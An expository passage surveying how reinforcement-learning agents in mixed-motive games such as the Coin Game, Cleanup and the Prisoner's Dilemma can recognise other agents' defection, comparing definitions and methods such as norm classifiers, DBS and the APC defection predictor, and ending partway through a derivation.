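# Inferring other agents' defection from local observations in multi-agent learning

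## Mixed-motive games and the need to recognise defection

In a mixed-motive game, the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Fishing crews that share a fishery are in this position, because every crew does better if the stock lasts, but each does a little better still by taking more than its share. Multi-agent reinforcement learning studies several programs ("agents") that learn by trial and error in one environment, and researchers in the field build small simulated games of this kind to find out when cooperation develops. In these games, "defection" roughly means raising one's own score at the others' expense. Agents need to recognise defection because an agent that cooperates with everyone can be exploited, but often they have only their own partial view and reward to go by.

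*Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017) introduces the Coin Game, a simple mixed-motive game. Two agents, red and blue, move around a 5 × 5 board on which red and blue coins appear. An agent earns 1 point for any coin it picks up, but if the coin has the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. If a red coin is on the board at one step, and at the next step the coin is gone and red's reward is −2, red can conclude that blue took it.

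Red can conclude that blue took the coin, since nothing else in the rules makes red lose 2 points, but it can't yet tell why. An untrained agent moves more or less at random and walks over coins of both colours by accident. An agent that has learned to maximise its own score takes every coin it can reach, because a red coin is worth as much to it as a blue one. Blue might also be retaliating for a blue coin that red took earlier. Red's evidence is the same in all three cases, though the sensible reply differs (wait, punish, or stop taking blue coins). Inference would be harder with a third player and a view of only part of the board, because red might not even know who took the coin.

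### The game model

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term "sequential social dilemma" for a mixed-motive game that runs over many steps, where cooperating and defecting are patterns of behaviour and selfish play leaves everyone worse off. The paper models it as a partially observable Markov game. *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) represents such a game with six parts.

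The game has $N$ agents and a set of states $\mathcal{S}$. Each state $s$ describes the whole world at one moment, including every agent's position and every coin. Agent $i$ receives only a local observation $o^i$ from the set $\mathcal{O}^i$, usually a window of squares around itself, and then picks an action $a^i$ from $\mathcal{A}^i$. All agents act at once, and their actions form the joint action $\vec{a} = (a^1, \dots, a^N)$. The transition function $T$ gives the probability of each next state, and $R^i(s, \vec{a})$ gives agent $i$ its reward. Because $R^i$ and $T$ both depend on the joint action, another agent can harm $i$ by lowering its reward now or by moving the world into a state where $i$ will receive less reward later.

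A policy $\pi^i(a^i \mid o^i)$ gives the probability of each action for each observation. An agent learns by adjusting its policy to raise the expected discounted return, the sum of $\gamma^t R^i(s_t, \vec{a}_t)$ over all steps $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the default in Leibo and colleagues' experiments, a reward of 1 received 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37.

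Two forecasts of this return come up constantly. The state value $V$ is the return that agent $i$ can expect from a state onwards, and the action value $Q$ is the return it can expect if the agents take a particular joint action first and then go on with their policies:

$$V^i(s) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R^i(s_t, \vec{a}_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big], \qquad Q^i(s, \vec{a}) = R^i(s, \vec{a}) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V^i(s')\big],$$

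where $s'$ is the next state. Both hold only for a given set of policies, so when blue changes its behaviour, red's $V$ changes too. In practice an agent has to learn an estimate of them from its observations, since it never sees $s$.

Under decentralised training, each agent learns only from its own observations and rewards, and never sees another agent's reward, policy or observations. The usual alternative, centralised training, lets a shared controller use everyone's information while the agents learn. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes centralised training as impractical for self-interested agents, because they would have to share private information. Some methods fall between the two. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues,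 2018), agents trained to dislike unequal outcomes can see a running average of every player's reward, which makes a free-rider much easier to spot.

The observer, $i$, is the agent that does the inferring, and the target, $j$, is the agent whose behaviour it judges. In the strict decentralised case, the observer has its own rewards and its local observation trajectory, which consists of the partial views it has recorded, including any visible actions.

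### The games and their payoffs

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and its partner gets 0. (Published payoffs vary slightly. Leibo and colleagues give the lone defector 4, and Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SocialJax*, give its partner −1.) Leibo and colleagues distinguish two motives for defecting, greed and fear, and the Prisoner's Dilemma has both. Greed is present when exploiting a cooperator gives a higher payoff than mutual cooperation, here 5 against 3. Fear is present when mutual defection gives a higher payoff than being the only cooperator, here 1 against 0.

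The public goods game extends this to $n$ players. Each holds an endowment $e$ and decides whether to put it into a common pool. The pool grows by a factor of $r$, and all players receive equal shares, whether or not they contributed. Tang and colleagues use $n = 5$, $e = 1$ and $r = 3$, so each contributed unit returns $3/5 = 0.6$ to every player. Contributing therefore leaves a player 0.4 worse off and each of the other four 0.6 better off. If all five contribute, each gains 2, but a lone free-rider gains 2.4.

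In the grid games, an agent has to go somewhere and do something before anyone can say that it cooperated. The first four rows of the table follow Tang and colleagues' versions of the games, and the last two follow Hughes and colleagues' versions.

| Game | Players | Rules and payoffs | Selfish play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 2 | Any coin: +1 to the taker. A coin of the other agent's colour also costs that agent 2. | Taking every coin |
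| Sequential Snowdrift | 4 | Clearing a pile of snow: +6 to everyone, −4 to the clearer. | Waiting for others to clear |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | Stag: 10, shared, and it takes at least two hunters. Hare: 1, for a single hunter. | Hunting hares |
| Foraging | 12 | Common berry: +3. Forbidden berry: +4, for a few "special" agents only; harvesting it permanently lowers common berries to 1. | Harvesting forbidden berries |
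| Cleanup | 5 | Apple: +1. Waste builds up in the water supply and slows apple growth, in the end to zero. Cleaning earns nothing. | Staying among the apples |
| Harvest | 5 | Apple: +1. Apples regrow faster the more apples stand nearby, and never in an emptied area. | Picking as fast as possible |

These games differ in why an agent would defect. In Snowdrift there is greed without fear. An agent that clears a pile alone still nets 2, which beats the 0 it gets if nobody clears, but letting someone else do it nets 6. The survey *Evolutionary games on graphs* considers two drivers who share the work when both shovel. Their game is a Snowdrift game if the benefit of getting home exceeds the cost of shovelling, and a Prisoner's Dilemma if the cost is greater than the benefit but less than twice as great. (*Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and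 Planning*, by Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), uses a grid version in which agents that remove a pile together also split the cost of 4.) In Stag Hunt there is fear without greed. Two agents on a stag get 5 each, so neither has reason to leave for a hare, but an agent that waits at the stag alone gets nothing. Tang and colleagues count hare-hunting as defection even though a hare-hunter takes nothing from anybody, which suggests that the word has more than one definition.

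The games also differ in how the harm reaches the observer, which matters more for recognising defection. In the Coin Game, the observer immediately receives a reward of −2. A free-rider in Cleanup or Snowdrift never causes a negative reward; the observer just misses out on apples or points it would otherwise have had. Harvest adds a delay. In Guo and colleagues' version, an empty spot regrows its apple with probability 0.025 per step if at least three apples stand within two squares, 0.005 if there are two, 0.001 if there is one, and 0 if there are none. An agent that picks one apple too many doesn't change the others' rewards at that step, but it reduces the later rewards of everyone who would have picked there.

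### Why selfish learners end up defecting

Take a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Let $p$ be the probability that the learner cooperates and $q$ the probability that its partner does. The learner's expected payoff is

$$U = 3pq + 5(1-p)q + (1-p)(1-q), \qquad \frac{\partial U}{\partial p} = -(1+q).$$

The slope is negative for every $q$, so a learner that follows it cooperates less and less whatever its partner does. The same holds in the public goods game, where the slope is a constant −0.4.

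Independent learners seldom learn to cooperate even when the game is repeated, although a partner can then answer defection with defection and policies that sustain cooperation exist. Early in training the partner's policy is close to random, so it cooperates about as often after the agent defects as after the agent cooperates. Defecting therefore brings an immediate gain and hardly any later penalty. Both agents learn this, and once both always defect, neither can gain by changing alone. Lerer and Peysakhovich tested this with learners that remembered the previous round, in games of about 20 rounds on average, starting as if both had just cooperated. Cooperation emerged reliably only when they lowered the temptation to defect so far that cooperating was the better choice anyway and the game was no longer a dilemma. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) found the same pattern in *Learning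 with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. Over 50 training runs, independent learners averaged −1.98 per round, close to the payoff of −2 for mutual defection and well below the −1 for mutual cooperation.

Selfishly trained agents also do badly in grid games. In Lerer and Peysakhovich's Coin Game, two such agents ended with about 2 points each, against 68 for agents trained on the sum of both scores. But when a selfish agent was paired with one of those cooperators, it collected 109 points while the cooperator scored −56, so training agents to cooperate is not enough by itself. Guo and colleagues trained agents once on their own rewards and once on a reward common to the group. With the common reward, the average return rose from 39 to 164 in their version of the Coin Game, from 67 to 420 in an open Harvest map, and from 0 to 970 in Cleanup. So the agents can learn to cooperate, and it is mostly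 their incentives that prevent it. A common reward removes the incentive to defect, but only by dropping the assumption that the agents have separate interests.

### What conditional cooperation and punishment require

One solution is to cooperate only with those who cooperate. The best-known rule of this kind is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. Lerer and Peysakhovich note that it can't be exploited for long, cooperates fully with other conditional cooperators, can return to cooperation after an accidental defection, and is simple enough for a partner to work out that cooperating is the best reply.

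To copy a partner's last move, though, an agent has to know whether that move was cooperation or defection. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the rules label the two actions. In the Coin Game, the blue player's step left harms the red player only if it lands on a red coin. In Cleanup, an agent standing among the apples may be free-riding, or it may have just returned from a long stretch of cleaning that the observer never saw. The agent also needs memory. Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that an agent acting only on the current state of the board cannot sustain cooperation in the Coin Game, because the board doesn't show who took which coin. If an agent playing tit-for-tat mistakes cooperation for defection, it retaliates against a cooperator.

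Punishment is the other way to resolve the dilemma. The observer gives up $c$ of its own payoff to fine the target $\delta$. In the public goods game above, contributing becomes the better choice if the expected fine for free-riding exceeds the expected fine for contributing by more than 0.4. The fines therefore have to fall mainly on free-riders. If they hit contributors just as often, the gap of 0.4 is unchanged and everyone is worse off.

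Tang and colleagues added a punishment action to several standard learning methods and report that independent learners often still failed to cooperate. In the Coin Game, agents trained with one method, which mixes their rewards, learned to leave each other's coins alone, and agents trained with two other methods partly learned to. Plain independent learners kept collecting coins selfishly. They never learned to punish effectively, or that taking the other agent's coins would bring a penalty. Tang and colleagues' own method, Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation (APC), trains a separate network to identify harmful actions and punishes based on its output.

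### Opponent modelling

Researchers have long built models of other agents from their behaviour, which they call opponent modelling even when the "opponent" is a partner. The model may cover the other agent's actions, goals or general type. In fictitious play, which dates from 1951, a player counts how often the other has chosen each action and plays the best reply to those frequencies. Later methods predict sequences of actions. Friend-or-foe learning assumes that every other agent is either fully cooperative or fully hostile, which poorly fits games where an agent may be somewhat of both.

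Foerster and colleagues went further with LOLA, a learning rule that accounts for how the agent's own behaviour will change what its opponent learns next. In its basic form, LOLA uses the opponent's policy parameters directly. When it has no access to them, it estimates them by finding the policy that makes the opponent's recorded actions most probable. In the Coin Game, LOLA agents with direct access picked coins of their own colour around 80% of the time, compared with around 60% for agents that had to estimate the parameters and about 50% expected from indiscriminate picking. According to *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), an improved version of LOLA cooperates in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma when it looks a few learning steps ahead, but when it looks many steps ahead, both agents try to extort each other and end up defecting.

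Kong and colleagues deal with the partial view more directly. Their agent converts its own observation into a guess at what the other agent sees and predicts the other's action from that guess.

Even a perfect forecast of blue's actions in the Coin Game would not tell red how harmful those actions are. Red could know for certain that blue will step left and still not know whether the step will make red lose 2 points, or how much worse it is for red than the other steps blue could take. A defection predictor, the kind of model APC uses, scores the target's possible actions by how much they harm the observer.

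## What counts as defection

Researchers use "defection" to mean harming the observer, following a selfish policy, breaking a norm that the group enforces, or deliberately trying to exploit a partner. The choice of meaning hardly matters in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the action labelled "defect" both harms the partner and benefits the player who takes it. In the grid games, an action may fit only some of these meanings, so a predictor that is accurate for one can be wrong for another.

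### Harm to the observer

Whether an action lowers the observer's reward depends on the harm baseline, the alternative behaviour against which one judges it. Let $Q^i(s, a^j, a^{-j})$ be the observer's action value when the target takes action $a^j$ and everyone else takes the actions $a^{-j}$. The target defects against $i$ if

$$Q^i(s, a^j, a^{-j}) < b^i(s, a^{-j}),$$

where $b^i$ is the baseline. One natural choice is the average over everything the target could have done:

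$$b^i(s, a^{-j}) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}^j|} \sum_{a' \in \mathcal{A}^j} Q^i(s, a', a^{-j}).$$

Suppose blue stands next to a red coin and has four possible moves, one of which lands on the coin. If we count only the immediate reward, red gets −2 from that move and 0 from each of the others. The baseline is the average, −0.5, so only taking the coin falls below it. The same is true if the baseline is instead what red would have received if blue had stood still.

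The two baselines give different results when the target can clear snow. Suppose the target has five actions, one of which clears a pile and gives the observer 6, while the other four give 0. The average is 1.2, so every action except clearing counts as defection under the average baseline, but none does when the baseline is standing still. A stricter baseline, the best outcome the target could have given the observer, would count anything less as defection.

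Under all these baselines, defection is relative to one observer. The target's own gain, its habits and its reasons play no part.

### An uncooperative policy

Leibo and colleagues, who apply the word to whole policies, take a cooperative policy $\pi^C$ and a defecting policy $\pi^D$, let them play each other from some starting state, and record four long-run payoffs. $R$ is what each player gets if both follow $\pi^C$, and $P$ is what each gets if both follow $\pi^D$. If only one player defects, it gets $T$ and the cooperator gets $S$. The game is a sequential social dilemma if, for some state, these payoffs satisfy

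1. $R > P$, so mutual cooperation beats mutual defection;
2. $R > S$, so mutual cooperation beats being the only cooperator;
3. $2R > T + S$, so mutual cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other;
4. $T > R$ (greed) or $P > S$ (fear).

This leaves open which policies belong in which class. Leibo and colleagues suggest measuring some behaviour and setting two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold are cooperative, those above the higher one are defecting, and those in between are neither. In their game Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 point each and can fire a beam. Hitting the rival twice removes it for a while, which earns nothing directly but leaves the shooter alone with the apples. Leibo and colleagues measured how often a policy fired the beam while both agents were in play. Taking apples doesn't count as defection, even though the rival can't have an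 apple the other agent has taken.

Researchers obtained cooperators by training agents where apples were plentiful and removals short, and defectors by training agents where apples were scarce and removals long. They matched the two kinds against each other and averaged the scores into a payoff table. Most of the tables that satisfied the inequalities for a social dilemma were Prisoner's Dilemmas, but some settings produced no dilemma. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes the dilemma here as measured instead of assumed.

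Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, define a sequential prisoner's dilemma more narrowly, requiring both greed ($T > R$) and fear ($P > S$) as well as $R > P$, $R > S$ and $2R > T + S$. They also drop the two separate classes and require only that $\pi^C$ be more cooperative than $\pi^D$. They produce intermediate policies by mixing a cooperative and a selfish policy in different proportions. The resulting "cooperation degree" only ranks policies, so a policy at 0.6 is more cooperative than one at 0.3 but not twice as cooperative.

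Apple-Pear, one of the test games, has one apple and one pear. The blue agent gets 1 for the apple and 0.5 for the pear, and the red agent gets the reverse. Each step carries a penalty of 0.01. A cooperative agent collects only the fruit it prefers, so two cooperators earn a total of 2 before step penalties. A fully defecting agent tries to collect both fruits if the reward exceeds the penalty for walking there. If it succeeds, it earns 1.5 and its partner earns nothing.

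Leibo and colleagues' formulas assume two interchangeable players. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) writes the inequalities separately for each agent to cover games where their payoffs differ. For larger groups, *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) requires that the group does better when an agent cooperates than when it defects, that an agent may do better for itself by defecting, and that everyone prefers mutual cooperation to mutual defection. It measures group welfare as the sum of all agents' rewards, so a policy can be uncooperative without reducing a particular observer's reward.

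### A breach of a norm the group enforces

A group's punishments can also determine what counts as defection. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) built agents that learn this from other agents' punishments. In their simulations, a behaviour is a transgression only if the group has punished similar behaviour before.

Agents punish with a short-range "zap". The first zap freezes its target for 25 steps and leaves a mark. A second zap while the mark lasts takes away 10 of the target's points and removes it for another 25 steps. An agent has an opportunity to punish whenever another agent is in range. Vinitsky and colleagues count a zap as disapproval and the absence of a zap as approval. All agents receive a record of every such opportunity anywhere on the map, including what the potential punisher saw and whether it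 zapped.

Each agent trains its own classifier $\Psi$ on this record, and Vinitsky and colleagues call the whole design the classifier norm model. The classifier's input $c$ is a single image, the potential punisher's view just before its decision. The label $z$ is 1 if the agent fired and 0 if it didn't. Over $M$ opportunities, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{M} \sum_{(c,z)} \big[ z \log \Psi(c) + (1 - z) \log(1 - \Psi(c)) \big].$$

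In the implementation, zaps and non-zaps carry equal total weight, although each batch contains at most 32 zaps and 1,024 non-zaps. A score above 0.5 therefore means, roughly, that the view is more typical of moments when agents zapped than of moments when they didn't. An agent gets a bonus for zapping when its own classifier gives a score of at least 0.5, and a penalty for zapping when the score is lower. In most of the experiments, the penalty is twice as large as the bonus.

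The classifier can judge an agent from one image because agents change colour. An agent takes on the colour of the berry it last planted and may turn grey when it eats, so a grey agent is usually a free-rider. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to scolding a child whose face is covered in chocolate without having seen the child take it. They acknowledge that the classifier can't learn norms about behaviour that leaves no visible trace.

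In Allelopathic Harvest, one of the two games tested, 16 agents plant and eat berries of three colours, and each colour grows faster the larger its share of the patches. Half the agents get double reward from red berries and the other half from green. The group does best by agreeing on a colour, but every agent would rather eat than plant. Over 20 runs, the leading colour averaged more than half of all berries when agents had the classifier, and these agents earned more than the same learners without it. The number of zaps hardly changed, so the gain must have come from how agents used them. Returns also rose in the other game, a version of Cleanup in which the group has to settle on one of two kinds of pollution to clean.

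Some runs of Allelopathic Harvest settled on blue berries, which no agent prefers. In such a group, an agent that replants blue patches as red is breaking the norm, even if the observer is one of the agents that get double reward from red. The classifier's labels come from the group's zaps, and its training doesn't use the observer's own berries. An observer can therefore learn about offences that never harmed it, but it can also learn to punish behaviour that would benefit it.

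The labels also reflect whatever reasons the agents had for zapping. Agents in both games zap rivals to get at food, and Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that the early norm may have been simply to zap anyone who might compete for a visible berry. High accuracy at predicting zaps is therefore weak evidence that the classifier recognises free-riding.

Two variations in the Cleanup game show how fragile the signal is. When each agent learned only from the punishments it observed itself, the group beat the learners without a classifier but fell short of groups with the public record. When the classifier kept learning throughout training, instead of stopping after 50 million steps as usual, returns rose early and then collapsed. One possible cause is that agents gave up free-riding faster than they gave up zapping, so cooperators kept getting zapped and the classifier learned to recommend zapping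 them. Another is that the classifier stopped recognizing free-riding once it had become rare. Tang and colleagues ran a method of the same name in the Coin Game, where both agents ended up punishing every action and never learned to collect coins. This was probably a harsh test, because two punishers provide little basis for learning a group norm.

### Intent to exploit

Intent to exploit requires that the target meant to take the action and meant to profit from the observer's cooperation. *Accident or Intention* (Au and Nau, 2006) studies the first condition in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with noise, where each intended move has a 10% chance of turning into its opposite. The flipped move counts for the score, and neither player finds out that it was an accident. Two tit-for-tat players do badly here because one accidental defection can set off a long series of retaliations.

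Au and Nau's program, the Derived Belief Strategy (DBS), builds a model of the other player and looks for departures from it. The model has four rules, one for each possible outcome of the previous round, and starts as tit-for-tat. If the other player responds to the same outcome in the same way several times in a row, DBS treats that response as a fixed rule, such as "after mutual cooperation, it cooperates". When a move breaks a fixed rule, DBS starts a count and keeps playing as if nothing had changed. A move that fits the rule resets the count to zero. DBS treats the change in behaviour as real only when the count exceeds a threshold, which is 4 in their best version.

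Au and Nau's reason for waiting so long is that a program that forgives only isolated defections would often break off cooperation with a well-meaning partner. In a game of 200 rounds at this noise level, the probability that accidents occur in two consecutive rounds at least once is 0.84, and for three consecutive rounds it is 0.16.

DBS came third among 165 contestants in a 2005 competition, with an average score of 408.0. Tit-for-tat came 33rd with 388.2. The two programs ahead of DBS had helper programs that gave up their own points to raise the leaders' scores. Against opponents outside such teams, DBS reached mutual cooperation in 54% of rounds and tit-for-tat in 33%. DBS cooperated while its opponent defected in 15% of rounds, compared with 20% for tit-for-tat, so its patience didn't make it easier to exploit in this field of opponents.

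Au and Nau describe a "hypocrite" that could exploit DBS by playing tit-for-tat most of the time and occasionally defecting on purpose. DBS can't tell these defections from noise because its only sign of an accident is that the pattern doesn't persist. In an experiment, players can be given information about intended moves directly. *Its the thought that counts* studies how people in a noisy repeated Prisoner's Dilemma use this information along with data on outcomes.

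DBS does not address whether the target meant to profit from the observer's cooperation, and it isn't obvious what that would mean for simple learning agents. A selfish blue agent takes a red coin because it is worth 1 point. Red's loss isn't part of blue's reward, so blue would take the coin just as readily if red lost nothing. One can call this exploitation or indifference, and the difference matters if the observer wants to know whether blue will go out of its way to do harm.

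### Five hard cases

Blue may step onto a red coin by accident. In Leibo and colleagues' experiments, even late in training an agent picked a random action one time in ten. The observer still loses 2 points, so blue defected by the harm meaning. Blue did not defect by the policy or intent meanings, because one stray step doesn't make its policy uncooperative and the step was unintended. Under a norm, the answer depends on what the group punishes, and a classifier that sees only the traces of an act would treat accidental and deliberate acts alike.

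An agent that stands next to a snow pile without clearing it may be defecting by failing to help. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) separates commons dilemmas, in which agents use up a shared resource, from public goods dilemmas, such as the snow pile, in which somebody has to give something up to produce a benefit that everyone shares. The free-rider only withholds a benefit, so whether it counts as defecting depends on the baseline used to measure harm. Even the average baseline gives odd results. If all four agents ignore the same pile, each of the other three has harmed the observer, because each could have cleared it. If one of them clears it, the remaining two have done no harm at that step, since the observer gets its 6 points anyway. This baseline would therefore miss a habitual free-rider as long as somebody else did the work,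 although the free-rider's policy is still uncooperative and a group that punishes free-riding would catch it. Intent is also hard to infer, because the agent may be waiting for others or may not have seen the pile.

**Harm to a third party.** If a green player is added to the Coin Game and blue takes a green coin, blue gains 1, green loses 2, and red, the observer, gets 0. Red is unharmed under any baseline that looks only at this step. But the group loses a point, so a policy of taking green's coins is uncooperative under the sum-of-rewards definition. If green or anyone else punishes blue, red could learn about it from a public record of punishments. Red also has a selfish reason to care, because an agent that takes green's coins will probably take red's too.

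**Justified retaliation.** Blue takes a red coin because red has just taken a blue one. This harms red, but blue doesn't intend to exploit red. Au and Nau's program handles this case correctly. The tit-for-tat rules it starts with predict that the other player will defect after the program does, so the retaliation doesn't count as a departure from those rules. The group's norm permits the retaliation unless the group punishes agents that retaliate.

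Under the policy meaning, what counts as defection depends on which policies are compared. Take the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs per round of $R = 3$, $P = 1$, $T = 5$ and $S = 0$, and let $\gamma = 0.99$. If $\pi^C$ is "always cooperate" and $\pi^D$ is "always defect", the discounted totals are $R = 300$, $P = 100$, $T = 500$ and $S = 0$, and all five of Wang and colleagues' inequalities hold. Now let $\pi^C$ be tit-for-tat. The defector earns 5 in the first round but only 1 in each later round, so $T$ falls to $5 + 0.99 \times 100 = 104$ and $S$ rises to 99. The greed condition ($T > R$) now fails and only the fear condition ($P > S$) holds, so the game is still a social dilemma in Leibo and colleagues' sense but no longer a sequential prisoner's dilemma. Sorting policies by how often they defect doesn't work either, because tit-for-tat defects almost constantly against a defector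 and never against a steady cooperator.

In **a purely competitive contest**, two agents race for the only apple, and blue gets there first. This harms red, which would otherwise have had the apple. But if the two players' rewards always add up to the same total $K$, then in a symmetric game $R$ and $P$ both equal $K/2$. A dilemma requires $R > P$, so there is no dilemma here and no cooperative policy to depart from. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) instead defines a dilemma as a game whose worst equilibrium yields a lower total than the best joint policy, which a fixed total also rules out. Blue deliberately gained at red's expense, but red wasn't cooperating, so blue had no cooperation to exploit. A group might still punish this, as Vinitsky and colleagues' agents did when they zapped rivals over berries. But an observer that punishes the winner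 of every race it loses gives up reward to do so and cannot gain cooperation in return.

| Case | Harms the observer? | Uncooperative policy? | Breaks a norm? | Intent to exploit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | Yes | No, if rare | If the group punishes it | No |
| Not clearing snow | Depends on the baseline and on whether others clear it | Yes, if habitual | If the group punishes it | Unclear |
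| Taking a third player's coin | No | Yes, if habitual | If the group punishes it | Possibly, towards the third player |
| Retaliation | Yes | Depends on the partner | If the group punishes it | No |
| Winning a pure contest | Yes | No | If the group punishes it | No |

### What the observer's reward can reveal

A predictor trained only on the observer's reward, like Tang and colleagues', can capture only harm to the observer. Even a perfect version would flag the accident, the retaliation and the lost race, and would miss the theft from green. Tang and colleagues exclude fines from the reward the predictor learns from, so it doesn't count a fine as a defection, but it can still count a partner's retaliation as one if the partner retaliates by taking coins. One of their tests fits this reading. In the public goods game and Stag Hunt, APC at first heavily punished agents that acted at random,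 which have no intent, as well as agents that always defected.

The other meanings require information that the reward doesn't contain. To judge a policy, the observer needs a record of the target's behaviour over time and, in a larger group, some idea of how much that behaviour harms everyone else. It can learn a norm only from the group's punishments. To judge intent, it must at least remember what it did to the target beforehand and see whether the behaviour persists, and knowing what the target could see would help. An agent with only a local view can get some of this information. It knows its own past actions, for example, so it can often recognise retaliation.

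*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) distinguishes direct defection, free-riding, coordination failure and delayed collective harm, any of which can lower an observer's reward. In the Coin Game between two trained selfish agents, the different meanings of defection mostly coincide, because nearly every coin an agent takes from its partner is harmful, deliberate and part of a selfish policy. A high score in that game therefore can't show which meaning a predictor has learned.

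## Training a defection predictor from the observer's own reward

Tang and colleagues train APC's defection predictor, a neural network, on the observer's own reward from the game, without labels marking actions as cooperative or defecting.

### Inputs, network and output

At each step, the predictor receives observer $i$'s local observation $o^i$ and the actions $a^{-j}$ of every agent except the target $j$. The list of actions has a fixed length, with −1 in place of the action of any agent outside $i$'s view. The predictor outputs a probability distribution $\sigma$ over $j$'s possible actions. The observer then counts $j$'s actual action $a^j$ as a defection if $\sigma(a^j)$ is greater than $1/|\mathcal{A}^j|$, each action's probability under a uniform distribution.

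The network takes the observation as a stack of grids of zeros and ones. Two convolutional layers detect local patterns, such as a coin next to an agent, anywhere on the board. Their output passes through an LSTM, a layer that carries information over from earlier steps, and then through fully connected layers that produce one number per action. Each agent has its own predictor and shares no parameters with the others.

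In the Coin Game, red's predictor takes the board and red's own move as input and returns four probabilities, one for each direction blue could step. If a red coin lies to blue's left, a well-trained predictor puts most of the probability on "left".

### An imaginary adversary in the target's place

The predictor $\mu^i$ learns by maximising

$$J(\mu^i) = \mathbb{E}_{a^j \sim \sigma}\big[-r^i(s, \vec{a})\big] + \beta H(\sigma), \qquad H(\sigma) = -\sum_{a} \sigma(a) \log \sigma(a).$$

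The first term is the negative of the observer's expected reward when $j$'s action is drawn from $\sigma$. The second is a bonus for spreading probability across actions. The entropy $H$ is zero when one action has all the probability and highest when all actions are equally likely, and $\beta$ sets the bonus's weight relative to the reward. Tang and colleagues include the entropy term to keep the distribution from settling on one action too early.

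An agent that controlled $j$ and wanted only to lower $i$'s reward would have the same objective, apart from the entropy bonus. So $\sigma$ describes how an imaginary adversary would act in $j$'s place, not what $j$ will do. If a red coin lies to blue's left, $\sigma$ gives "left" a high probability even if blue has never taken a red coin. The predictor would therefore be very inaccurate about a cooperative blue's next moves, but this isn't a fault because it isn't meant to forecast them.

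Once the predictor has converged, Tang and colleagues freeze its parameters and train the agents' policies. In Vinitsky and colleagues' Cleanup experiments, returns collapsed when the norm classifier kept learning, which is one reason to keep the standard fixed. Freezing does little harm because the predictor's objective contains only the current step's reward. Red loses 2 points as soon as blue takes a red coin, whatever policies the two agents follow. A predictor of delayed harm would become less accurate as the policies changed, and so can this one if the observer can't see something that affects its reward.

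The idea of an adversary in the other player's seat is much older. Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994), introduced minimax-Q for games between two players with exactly opposed interests. The agent learns a value $Q(s, a^i, a^j)$ for each pair of actions and rates a state by what it can guarantee itself there:

$$V(s) = \max_{\pi} \min_{a^j} \sum_{a^i} \pi(a^i)\, Q(s, a^i, a^j).$$

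After each step, it moves $Q(s, a^i, a^j)$ partway towards $r + \gamma V(s')$, the reward it received plus the discounted value of the next state. This adversary looks ahead over the rest of the game, whereas APC's looks only at the current step. It also always picks the worst reply to the agent's policy, while APC's spreads its probability over several actions.

A more important difference than either of these is that the minimax-Q agent chooses its own actions as if the adversary were real. Littman tested the method in a simple soccer game on a 4 × 5 grid. He froze each trained policy and then trained a new opponent to beat it. The two minimax-Q policies still won 35% and 37.5% of their games, while the two ordinary Q-learning policies won none. But this caution made the agent slower to beat a weak opponent. When both methods trained against a player that moved at random, the minimax-Q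 agent later finished 6,500 games against that player in 100,000 steps, compared with 11,300 for ordinary Q-learning, although both won more than 99% of them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the same weakness more generally, noting that minimax-Q plays its equilibrium strategy even against opponents it could exploit.

In a mixed-motive game, expecting the worst prevents cooperation. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that expects the worst expects its partner to defect. It would then get 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it always defects. An APC agent avoids this because it uses the adversary only to judge what the other agent did. It trains its own policy on the rewards and fines it receives, which can include the rewards of playing with a cooperator.

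*Friend-or-Foe Q-Learning in General-Sum Games* (Littman, 2001) adds a second possibility, a partner that helps. *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that this method requires the agent to know in advance whether it faces an adversary or a collaborator. APC does not need this knowledge. It compares every other agent with the same imaginary enemy, and a cooperator is an agent whose actions seldom match the enemy's.

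### What the trained predictor converges to

Tang and colleagues don't solve for the best $\sigma$, which determines how the threshold and the severity scores behave. The short derivation here and the calculations based on it are not in their paper.

Fix what the observer sees and what everyone except $j$ does, and let $R(a)$ be the observer's expected immediate reward if $j$ takes action $a$. The predictor then has to choose probabilities that maximise

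$$-\sum_a \sigma(a) R(a) - \beta \sum_a \sigma(a) \log \sigma(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a \sigma(a) = 1.$$

With a multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint, setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma(a)$ to zero gives

$$-R(a) - \beta\big(\log \sigma(a) + 1\big) - \lambda = 0.$$

So $\log \sigma(a)$ equals $-R(a)/\beta$ plus a constant that is the same for every action, and therefore

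$$\sigma(a) = \frac{e^{-R(a)/\beta}}{\sum_{a'} e^{-R(a')/\beta}}.$$

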